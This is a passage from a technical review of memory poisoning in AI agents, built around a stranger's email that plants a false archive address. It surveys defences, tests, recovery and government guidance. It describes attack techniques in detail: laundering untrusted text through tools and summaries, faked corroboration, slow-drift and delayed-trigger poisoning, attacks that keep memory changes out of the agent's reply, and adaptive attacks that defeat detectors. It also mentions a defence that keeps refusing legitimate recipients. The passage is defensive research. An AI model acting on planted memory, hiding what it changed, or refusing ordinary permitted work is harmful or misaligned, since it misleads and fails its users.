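The second route is through a trusted tool that returns untrusted text. Suppose the office assistant has a trusted tool that searches the user's documents, and one of them is an attachment from the stranger. The search returns the archive address from that attachment, and a harness that labels results by tool marks it as trusted. Xu and colleagues avoid this by applying the tool's label only to the tool itself. If the tool reads outside data, its output inherits the trust level of that data.

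The third is manufactured corroboration, in which the stranger sends several emails from different accounts, all mentioning the same archive address. A system that trusts a statement more when several entries agree would raise the address's score, even though one person wrote all the emails.

### Why the text cannot settle it

A better reader might seem able to spot laundered text, but Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this. Consider any check that sees only text. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, such as the account number in a genuine rent notice, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. Then

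p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well any method could tell the text of genuine notices from that of forged ones. If TV is 0.1, a check that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the format and style perfectly, TV is 0 and the check accepts both equally often.

In the experiments, the strongest models usually flagged planted instructions when they summarised a session, because a genuine rent notice would not normally contain instructions for a language model. They rarely flagged a false account number, because genuine notices contain account numbers too. Even when the user had already stated the right account, permissions derived from such a summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's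 own words never allowed it.

### Authority bound to origin

Louck's June 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion about memory and proposes a defence. Its security rule is that no entry of untrusted origin may cause a consequential action unless independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises that action. Louck wrote a formal model of an agent that stores, retrieves and acts, then had a program explore every state the model could reach. This produced three theorems:

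- T1: A check that relies on an entry's content, or on a record of derivation that an attacker can break by rewriting the content, is unsafe. The program found a sequence that defeats it, in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- T2: Recording the origin when the agent writes the entry is necessary. With this step turned off, the model reached a state that broke the rule.
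- T3: Tying authority to the recorded origin, and raising it only through the two permitted routes, is sufficient. None of the 3,270 reachable states broke the rule.

The model has only three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two supporting sources. Louck also used the program to check that no single step can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. The argument that this holds for a memory of any size was worked out by hand. T2 likewise shows necessity only within the model.

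All three results assume that the harness uses an authenticated channel, such as the user's input box or a tool with a verified identity, to label every origin correctly. The attacker must not be able to forge labels, break the cryptography or approve actions as the user. The supporting sources must also be independent, which Louck defines as having separate identities and administrators and no shared data source.

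In the resulting system, outside content can never support a consequential action by itself, and neither can anything derived from it. If untrusted data goes into a tool call, the result comes out untrusted, so the harness does not need to know what happens inside the tool. On Thursday, the check would work like this:

1. The harness takes the archive address from the assistant's proposed message.
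2. It finds that a stored entry of untrusted origin supplied the address.
3. It looks for two independent trusted sources that give the same address, such as the employer's directory and a supplier register, and finds none.
4. It looks for the user's authorisation of this exact action. There is none, so it blocks the message and can ask her.

Her authorisation would work only once, for one tool, one recipient and one amount, so an attacker could not reuse it or change the recipient after she approved it.

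### The benchmark over eight models

Louck compared this design with stand-ins for three kinds of existing defence, using eight models from six companies. The figures are percentages. The last two columns cover legitimate actions. A lower figure in the final column is safer but means the user is asked more questions.

| Defence | Direct attacks succeeded | Laundering attacks succeeded | Corroborated actions allowed | Uncorroborated actions allowed without asking |
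|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracking derivation | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| CaMeL or FIDES style | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Authority bound to origin | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The undefended agent's rate is also 68%, so two of the defences did nothing against laundering. But Louck wrote the stand-ins, and the one for CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean. Its result reflects that assumption and is little evidence of how either system would perform if someone extended its labels to memory.

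Louck's own 0% follows almost directly from the design, because the benchmark gives the system correct labels and the system refuses any action that depends on text labelled untrusted. This result confirms that the software implements the rule, but doesn't show how often a real harness would mislabel something. A test with Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them, is somewhat more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none with it, because the labels were outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

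Another test removed the assumption that trusted sources are honest. One compromised source could not get a false value approved, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Requiring three sources reduced the success rate to zero. But fewer legitimate values would then have three sources, so the user would have to approve more actions herself.

Louck has released the code and data, but nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction. Xu and colleagues' work supports the claim that summaries hide where text came from, and their check also stopped every attack when its labels were correct. However, they built a different system and tested it on their own cases, so this is not a replication.

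### False facts that trigger no action

Louck's defence does not try to stop untrusted memories from influencing the agent's answers. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, August 2026) shows how much damage this influence can do. The study tested Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company, on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories.

For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short conversations containing the same wrong answer. For example, the user's history showed she had 20 Spotify playlists, but the number in the false conversations was 15. The false conversations contained no instructions, and nobody revised them by testing them on the system. These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the memory.

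Aegis screens each entry in four stages, the last using a language model. In a separate test, this screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless texts chosen to look suspicious. (The abstract reports the 83% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for the version without the language model.) Aegis rejected none of the 360 false entries, which, like MPBench's plausible false facts, had nothing wrong with them except that they were false.

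The remaining defence was ranking by provenance. When Aegis searches its memory, it adds a bonus for trusted entries to a score for similarity to the question. Ordinary trusted entries have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones 0, so a trusted entry ranks higher as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is below

0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight

With Aegis's default weights, this margin is 0.7 × 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the ranking hardly helped. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widens the margin to 0.544.

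| Contents of the memory | Trust weight | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not given | 85.0% |
| Poisoned | 0 | 30.0% |
| Poisoned | 0.15 | 31.7% |
| Poisoned | 0.35 | 47.5% |
| Poisoned, with many harmless untrusted entries | 0 | 31.7% |
| Poisoned, with many harmless untrusted entries | 0.35 | 70.0% |
| No poison, but the correct answers are untrusted | 0 | 85.8% |
| No poison, but the correct answers are untrusted | 0.35 | 4.2% |

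The 70.0% is inflated, because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer and hiding them also removed distractions. The last two rows show the harm to ordinary use. When the correct answers had come through an untrusted channel, the higher weight hid every one of them, and the agent mostly said it didn't know. The office assistant would therefore forget what clients had told it by email, which is much of what it needs to remember.

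The higher weight didn't remove all the poison, which still made up 8.8% of the text retrieved in the fourth row. In these tests, the higher weight hid genuine evidence more completely than it hid false entries, because the false entries matched the questions so well.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that can be untrusted, instead of lowering the untrusted text's score, but has not built this. The study covers one memory system, one search model and one question-answering model. An attacker who refined the false entries would probably do better.

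Louck's 100% for legitimate use measures permitted actions, while Karunanidhi's figures measure correct answers. Together, the results support applying the label when the agent acts rather than when it searches its memory. The office assistant could then use a client's email about new opening hours in an answer, with the source shown, but would need a further check before taking a recipient from it. The user would still sometimes get a false answer.

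### What a signature proves

Signatures like those in SMSR make a memory entry hard to forge, but a valid one answers only the first of these questions.

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the archive address |
|---|---|---|
| Has the entry changed since the assistant saved it? | A signature | No |
| Who supplied the information? | The origin recorded when the email arrived | An outside sender |
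| Is it true? | A source that knows, such as the employer's directory | The directory does not list the address |
| May contracts go there? | The user or her employer | Nobody has said so |

Signatures are more useful when the harness applies them earlier. In Fei and colleagues' design, the harness computes an authentication code for each user message on arrival. At compaction, ordinary software copies these messages unchanged, and a second code covers the complete list in order. The agent continues from the model's summary, but Progent receives only the authenticated messages. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits no actions. No harmful action succeeded in 40 attacked runs.

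The codes verify what the user typed, but they cannot verify a value that she leaves to a document, as when she asks the agent to pay the rent according to the landlord's latest notice. Genuine and forged notices arrive through the same mail tool, without the user's code. Fei and colleagues prove that the earlier limit on judging by text still applies here, so the harness has to authenticate the notice's source.

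Even that doesn't prove the notice is true. Mail servers can verify that a message came from the landlord's domain, but the landlord may have made a mistake, or someone may have broken into the account. A verified address also doesn't give the landlord the right to tell the assistant to forward a contract.

### Too many untrusted labels, and who may remove them

Strict labels tend to mark too much as untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, notes that a context's label quickly becomes too restrictive as the agent works. The single-label agent in the FIDES tests had this problem, and the office assistant would fare worse over time because nearly everything it learns by itself comes from mail.

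Labelling smaller pieces of text helps, but any part of a model's context can influence what it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts to label separately as an open problem. A system could also estimate which inputs influenced an output and ignore the labels of the rest. This gives the output a more useful label, but if the estimate misses an influence, text derived from an untrusted source may be labelled as trusted.

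Somebody has to be able to raise a label so that chosen untrusted data counts as trusted for a defined purpose. This is called endorsement in information-flow control. Without it, the assistant could never write to a new client whose address arrived by email. When Louck removed every way of raising a label, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

Whoever can mark untrusted data as trusted can undo the whole defence, so the model should not have that power alone. According to *APPA* (2026), a system called Prudentia lets the agent choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person. An agent that has read a persuasive email could make the wrong choice. Under Aegis's safer rule, a program that stores an entry may give it a lower trust level than its own but never a higher one.

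That leaves trusted outside sources and the user. The employer's directory, for example, can confirm an address without interrupting the user, but many legitimate values appear in no directory. The agent can ask her about those, but she may approve a stranger's address out of habit. Xu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover that risk, because it assumes that nobody tricks the user into giving a genuine confirmation.

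How long her approval lasts also matters. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing an agent's memory, the user approves one value for one tool, and the approval lasts as long as the system keeps its copy of the value. Louck's authorisations expire after a single use. Lasting approval suits a regular client's address, which she would otherwise have to confirm every week. But it would also let the assistant send contracts to the archive address once she had approved it for one harmless document. For contracts, the harness should require her approval each time and show her whose email the address came from.

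## Testing the isolation and recovering from a poisoned memory

The check on the archive address works only if the address still has its untrusted label when Thursday's session loads it, which a test of Monday's session alone cannot show. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system, with planted documents that agents stored in one session and retrieved in another. In the first session, FIDES blocked the attack in 99 of 101 cases. Its designers never promised to keep labels between tasks, and by the next session the label had disappeared in 101 of 110 cases. The attack succeeded in all 101 of those cases.

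### Why one session cannot show persistence

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results above, gives the agent one task per case and checks whether the attacker achieved their goal during that task. An agent that ignores a planted instruction but saves it to memory therefore counts as safe.

Yang and colleagues built their sequences from AgentDojo tasks, but scored the session with the planted passage separately from the later sessions. The table gives their results, in percent, for the passages that a model had revised over several rounds.

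| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the planted session | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once later | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 60.7 |
| Graphiti | 4.3 | 9.3 | 30.1 | 81.4 |
| Letta | 25.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Mem0 | 9.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 | 71.8 |
| Memora | 24.7 | 29.8 | 66.7 | 74.2 |

On Graphiti, a single-session test would have measured a 4.3% success rate for an attack that later affected 30.1% of runs. Part of that gap is because a run has several later tasks in which the attack can succeed, but even the average later task was more than twice as likely to go wrong as the task in the planted session. With the original, unrevised passages, the planted session had the higher rate on all five systems. The revision process selected passages for their later effect, as a real attacker would.

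### A test across sessions

A test of the office assistant could run as follows.

1. Fill the memory with a few weeks of harmless mail and tasks, and save a copy of the store.
2. Put one planted email in the inbox and give the assistant an ordinary task that involves reading it. Let the session end normally, so that every automatic write runs.
3. Compare the store with the saved copy, and record whether the planted content is there word for word, reworded, in part or not at all.
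4. Delete the email from the inbox, so that later sessions can get its content only from memory.
5. Start a new session with an unrelated task, such as drafting a holiday notice, then another with a related task, such as sending a contract. Neither request contains anything from the attacker.
6. Record every tool call, with its recipients and files, as well as the reply.
7. Continue with ordinary work for several more sessions, saving the store after each.
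8. Run the whole sequence again without the planted email.

The four grades in step 3 come from Yang and colleagues. A clean result in that step does not complete the test, because *MemPoison* found that checks made when records are written to memory let through harmless-looking records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or encounters a trigger.

The unrelated task in step 5 shows whether the poison spreads beyond tasks related to the attacker's goal. Testing only that task would miss most attacks, while testing only related tasks would exaggerate the danger in everyday use. In the agent tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved poisoned entries in 94% to 98% of tasks close to the attacker's goal and in 13% to 18% of distant ones. In related tasks, a retrieved entry affected the agent's behaviour in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini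 3.1.

The length of the test matters too. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems over sequences of up to 60 sessions. The effect of the poison faded on four of them, but on Letta the poison affected about 15% of tasks throughout.

Step 8 is the control. Ahad and colleagues excluded five of their 70 planted documents because the model broke the relevant rule just as often without them.

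Anyone comparing results should check how each paper defines "retrieval success". Dash and colleagues count poisoned writes that change later behaviour, while Yang and colleagues count later sessions in which the poisoned content is retrieved, whether or not it affects behaviour.

### Actions, words and ordinary work

The assistant's reply is poor evidence of what it did because it can be true but incomplete. On Thursday, for example, the assistant truthfully tells the user that it has sent the contract. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a MemGhost test case in which the false memory was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. MemGhost's emails are designed to keep memory changes like this out of the reply, and few users open the memory files to check.

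Ordinary software can check most actions by comparing the recipients in the log with the ones the task called for, but an agent's written output is harder to check. When Ahad and colleagues looked for forbidden customer and patient identifiers in their agents' reports, a text search found violations in 19% of outputs, while a model acting as judge found them in 88%, because many reports conveyed the identifier without using its exact name. A gap that wide is a reason to report both figures and have a person read a sample.

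Testers should also report ordinary task success alongside every attack rate, measured with and without an attack. Otherwise, a defence such as IsolateGPT, which completed almost no tasks, looks perfect. Ahad and colleagues found a similar problem with A-MemGuard, which blocked eight of ten legitimate compliance documents and still missed half of the planted ones. The attack can also reduce task success, which a tester would miss by reporting only whether the attacker's goal was achieved. On Letta, task completion was 69% with the original passages and 54% with the revised ones.

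### Attackers who adapt

Most published tests of defences reuse a fixed set of attack texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. A program proposed attack wordings, scored the system's responses and revised the best wordings. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online contest. In the originally published tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

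Two of the defences only change the prompt, by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Training with structured queries failed in every case tested. PIGuard did better than the other detectors, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

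These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to the office assistant lacks. For example, the program that attacked the detectors received their confidence scores, while the stranger gets no reply. But an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of a similar agent, as the MemGhost researchers did.

All 12 defences also depend on how a model responds to text. None resembles CaMeL's interpreter or a recipient check in the harness, so the results do not show that those would fail in the same way. An attacker would instead have to look for a wrong label, a gap in the policy or a careless user, and a test of such a design should cover all three.

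A fixed test set helps developers notice when an update has broken something that used to work. It isn't a good measure of how well the defence would resist a new attacker, especially if the developers tuned the defence on the same texts. Measuring that requires testers who know the design and have time to revise their attacks, and the testers need to include people as well as programs. On a selected subset of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues also checked all their successful attacks by hand, because the models that grade such tests can be fooled.

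### What 100 failed attacks can show

Suppose a tester runs 100 independent attacks on the office assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate p that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out only rates above about 3%. At a 3% rate, an attacker who sent another 100 such emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Fei and colleagues saw no harmful action in 40 attacked runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

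The calculation requires independent trials. Running ten emails ten times each gives much less information than running 100 different emails, because an email that fails once will probably fail again.

It also assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker will search for the rare wording that works and then keep using it. The attack success rate against the prompt-based defences above rose from about 1% to over 95% when only the attack texts changed. Running more trials with a fixed attack generator can't put an upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

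### Slow drift and delayed triggers

A tester who judges each step separately can also miss some attacks. A computer scientist at the University of Regina describes research with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, in four categories: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks could pass step-by-step checks until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack finally developed.

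The article names no models and gives no success or detection rates, so it is evidence that these patterns occur but doesn't show how often. The office assistant, for example, might receive one email saying that the records office has moved, another saying that it now accepts contracts electronically, and a third giving its new address. Each email changes the memory only slightly, and each change looks reasonable next to the previous one.

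To test for this, the tester should compare the latest saved copy of the store with both the previous day's copy and the one from the start of the sequence. The later sessions should include the dates, phrases and tasks that might trigger a delayed instruction. The test should run to its planned end even if the assistant seems to have returned to normal.

### When the model gets the blame

When an agent misbehaves in use, its operators first have to work out whether the fault lies in the model or in its memory. Ahad and colleagues call the tendency to blame the model for a memory attack the Misattribution Gap. They demonstrated it with an attack they call Semantic Norm Drift, in which someone uploads a document that reads like company policy to a memory that several agents share. The document might state that reports must include customer numbers, which the real rules forbid. The agents retrieve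 it, often cite it in their reasoning and comply. A classifier trained to detect memory poisoning raised no alarm at any of 508 checkpoints. (The abstract says the same of all four classifiers tested, but the detailed results show that two general-purpose ones flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports.)

The researchers then gave 64 of these failures to three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's error. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's headline claim is that the attribution system confidently identified the model as the cause every time, but this is true of only one method. All 64 were the researchers' own laboratory cases. The paper also describes 31 organisations as stuck in a cycle of pointless retraining, but these are the businesses that Microsoft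 caught planting promotional prompts. They were the source of the poisoning, and Microsoft reported nothing about retraining.

The warning is still useful, because retraining the model would leave the planted document in place. Ahad and colleagues prove that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce exactly the same session logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. The proof concerns what an investigator can learn by examining the model and its logs. Running the same model again with part of the memory removed gives additional information, and their Counterfactual Composition Test works this way:

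1. Run the task several times with the full memory, and continue only if the harm appears in most runs.
2. Sort the memory entries by how often the agent retrieves them.
3. Remove one entry, run the task several times again, and put the entry back if the harm persists.
4. Stop at the first entry whose removal makes the harm disappear.

The test found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack cases in which the harm could be reproduced. In the other three, the model kept printing patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because earlier outputs in memory were full of medical vocabulary. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but by the calculation above, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 19%.

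The number of reruns seriously limits this test. With 200 entries and five runs for each, it could need 1,000 reruns, all in a copy of the environment where the message tool sends nothing. The test also removes only one entry at a time. If the archive address is in both a stored fact and a saved procedure, removing either leaves the other in place, so the test identifies neither. Testing every pair of the 200 entries five times would take 99,500 runs.

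An investigator can't reliably identify a poisoned memory by reading the entries. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before making a payment. One looks suspicious by several automatic measures but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second prevents the theft. The DriftGuard system runs such experiments in advance and trains a smaller model on the results. That model then estimates the risk of each retrieved memory without rerunning the agent. These estimates could give an investigator a shortlist, but they may be wrong.

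### Restoring a clean memory

Suppose the user notices the archive address three weeks after the stranger's email arrived. Recovery has five steps: freeze writes, preserve the store, find what came from the suspect source, restore a clean version and retest.

The freeze has to cover every write channel, including scheduled runs, compaction, new procedures and automatic session records. It should also suspend expiry, which might otherwise delete evidence. The assistant can keep working without its memory during the freeze. The harness should block the archive address at once.

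Next, the operator makes a read-only copy of the memory store and its provenance records, the tool-call log, the instruction files and the list of scheduled tasks. Deleting the poisoned line before making this copy would destroy the best evidence of where it came from and what it influenced.

With provenance records, investigators can start at the email and trace every entry derived from it, every session that loaded one of those entries, and whatever those sessions wrote. Deleting only the original line may achieve little. In Yang and colleagues' tests with revised passages, 17.5% of the sessions in which Graphiti returned poisoned content involved only later copies of it, compared with 13.3% for A-MEM.

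Without provenance, the operator can search for the address itself, but this misses reworded or partial copies. The Counterfactual Composition Test becomes more practical once the operator has a group of suspect entries, because they can remove the whole group at once and see whether the harm stops.

The clean version must predate the first poisoned write, which may have happened long before anyone noticed the harm. In this example, it is Sunday's copy, made the night before the email arrived. Suppose that copy holds 340 entries and the assistant has added 60 in the weeks since. Four of the new entries derive from the email, 50 have complete records showing no link to it, and six have no record of origin. The operator restores the 340, adds back the 50 and asks the user about the six, which preserves most of what the assistant learned in that time. If the same stranger had written before,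 Sunday's copy would also need to be searched for entries derived from those earlier messages.

Restoring the memory file does not clean anything outside it. The planted text may also have reached an instruction file, a scheduled task or another agent's memory. The original email is still in the inbox, so the harness has to quarantine that email, or the assistant could read it and save the remark again. Restoring the file also doesn't undo the contracts that have already been sent, so the user has to tell the affected clients.

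Before the harness allows writes again, the retest repeats the incident with new wordings and across sessions. It should also include ordinary tasks, because a hasty repair can cause lasting harm. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that adds a new rule after each successful attack. An attacker can provoke it into adding a rule that stops the original attack but also continues to block legitimate work. If the office assistant responded to this incident by refusing every new recipient, it would pass the attack test but fail ordinary tasks that involve new recipients.

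### The poisoned email with every measure in place

On Monday the stranger's email arrives again, with the same remark that copies of signed contracts go to an archive address. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The table shows what each measure does and how it could fail.

| Measure | Effect on the attack | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | None, because the remark gives no order | |
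| Sandbox | None, because the mail, memory and message tools run outside it | |
| Partitioned context | The program for summarising mail has no step that writes to memory | The user adds "and remember anything useful" |
| Write gate | The form for facts has no field for recipients, so the harness rejects the entry | The address goes into a free-text field, and the detector misses it |
| Origin label | Marks the stored line as coming from an outside sender | The label disappears when the session ends |
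| Loading memory as data | Keeps the address away from the model that plans Thursday's task | The harness puts the memory file in that model's prompt |
| Recipient check | Blocks the message and asks the user | She approves it without reading |

For this request, partitioning stops the attack on Monday, because nothing saves the remark.

If the user has also asked the assistant to remember useful facts, the partition no longer keeps the remark out. The write gate may catch it, but the detectors tested earlier missed more than half of such plain remarks. A cautious designer will therefore assume that the remark gets into memory and that the recipient check has to stop the attack on Thursday. If the origin label has disappeared, the harness should treat the origin as unknown and still block the message.

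The recipient check is the last safeguard before a contract is sent, so it needs the most thorough testing, including tests with missing labels and tests in which real users judge approval requests. If the check has a bug or the user approves the address out of habit, the contract is sent. Her approval covers only that message, so she is asked again before the next contract is sent and may notice the problem then. The log shows where the first contract went, and recovery can start from there.

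The stranger's remark could also take effect through the user. If Monday's summary repeats it, she may believe it and enter the archive address in her own preferences. The harness would then record her as the source of the address, and a check that trusts her entries would let every later contract through. Showing the sender beside each claim in the summary gives her a chance to catch it. For contracts, the harness can also require the address to be in the employer's directory, no matter who entered it.

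## Checking the design against published guidance

Once the office assistant has passed its tests, the designer can compare it with what governments and industry groups recommend. Customers and auditors may ask for this comparison, and it may turn up a control the designer has overlooked. It can't replace the tests, because most guidance describes aims and leaves the mechanism to the designer.

### Who has issued guidance and whom it binds

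Almost all of the guidance is voluntary. The broadest government document on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC), two US agencies, and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It offers recommendations, with a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice.

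The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also published a blog post by David C that recommends deterministic safeguards against prompt injection. The post is not binding, but it can influence other guidance. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, cites the post when defining prompt injection.

OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Neither organisation can require anyone to follow its guidance.

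EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems in general. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The six agencies list the standard as further reading but don't explain how to apply it to agents.

### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies' strictest advice in the joint guidance is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The office assistant could summarise newsletters under that rule, but sending signed contracts is hard to describe as low-risk. A designer who keeps that feature departs from the agencies' main recommendation and should record why.

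The agencies recommend isolating agents through segmentation, separate domains for high-risk agents, and enclaves from which an agent cannot write to logs. They also suggest separate roles, such as an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator. For the office assistant, the reader would open mail and the actuator would send messages. The agencies want strict boundaries where one agent hands work to another, but they don't specify what may cross them. That detail matters because the attacks that got through CaMeL's fixed programs were carried in messages between agents.

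The rule about logs is more precise and easy to test. The harness should keep the log where the agent's tools and scripts cannot reach it, because a hijacked agent that can edit its log can erase the evidence an investigator needs. The agencies would also require a person to approve any request to delete logs.

For the context, they recommend a clear instruction hierarchy and want agents to consider how far to trust each source. They warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions, and they recommend several overlapping controls rather than relying on the hierarchy alone. They don't specify where memory belongs in the hierarchy, so an agent could load its whole memory into the system prompt and still have a clear hierarchy, even though the stranger's remark would be at the top.

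The guidance on provenance is to log which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved. In the archive address attack, the log would show that the assistant read a stranger's email on Monday and loaded its memory file on Thursday. It would connect the two events only if the stored line also recorded its origin, and even then it would help only after the contract had been sent.

The agencies recommend checking critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. This would help catch honest mistakes, but the agencies don't require the sources to be independent, so an attacker could fake the corroboration.

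For recovery, they recommend versioning and rollback to "known-good agent behaviours". An agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as its software, so an operator who restored last month's model, prompts and code but kept the current memory file would also keep the archive address.

The joint guidance describes memory as part of the attack surface, a source of text for the context, and something to monitor. It gives no rules for validating what an agent writes to memory, dividing the memory store, or filtering a summary before the harness saves it. Designers need to look elsewhere for those rules, for example in AWS's guidance.

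### Memory in the industry guidance

OWASP's article on ASI06 focuses much more on memory. Its author, who co-leads the entry, argues that memory files, hooks and local settings belong to the agent's trusted operating environment and deserve the same scrutiny as credentials. The article includes one worked case, MemoryTrap, but no list of controls.

*OWASP ASI06*, a summary by PointGuard AI, lists five defences: validating content before storage, dividing memory by user and tenant, scoring provenance, letting unverified entries decay, and having a person review high-risk recalls. PointGuard AI sells such defences, and it is unclear how much of the list comes from OWASP and how much from the company. All five resemble controls discussed earlier, but Karunanidhi's results are a reason to use provenance scores to check actions rather than to rank search results.

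OWASP also released an open-source tool, Agent Memory Guard, on 1 June 2026 to protect memory while an agent runs, according to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*. If the tool judges entries by their content, it will probably have the same difficulty with plain false statements as the detectors Dash and colleagues tested.

The Forum's brief, published two days later, describes how corrupt information in memory can mislead an agent long after the source has gone, and identifies the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone and favours limits outside the model's reasoning, such as restricted tools. It also warns that approval prompts may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them.

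The brief is weaker on who should do the work. It divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, harness suppliers, outside services and users, and makes model developers responsible for defending against memory poisoning. Harness suppliers are often better placed to fix weaknesses in prompts and system design, but the brief assigns them no duties concerning memory.

MITRE's *Memory*, the ATLAS entry for this attack, gives it the identifier AML.T0080.000, which helps investigators recognise when two incident reports describe the same technique. The entry explains the attack in terms of users controlling memory through ordinary conversation, for example by asking the model to remember a preference. That fits the explicit-instruction channel but not compaction or saved procedures, which need no such request. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, links attacks to countermeasures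 through the artifacts both involve, such as files and messages. It has no artifacts for this entry yet, so a designer cannot use it to trace this attack to a defence.

### NIST's unfinished work

NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing more detailed guidance. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to apply, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 has federal agencies write that term, or SI, in place of AI. NIST has left older documents unchanged, so a reviewer should search for both terms.

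NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, puts the volume on AI agents last of five and schedules the series for completion in 2027. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June, but on 20 October the project's page still had only the January outline, which covers predictive AI.

Work on agents' identities is further along. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

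The separation supports checks like the harness's recipient check, which applies whatever the model has decided. But identity alone would not stop the archive address attack. The assistant sends the contract under its own identity, with permission to send messages, and the record correctly shows that it acted for its user but not that a stranger supplied the address.

Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that the initial plan for NIST's project included tracking the provenance of user prompts and data sources, so NIST may address that later. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

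NIST, NSA and CISA published the newest guidance on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. The NSA and CISA had already co-written the joint guidance in May, although the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

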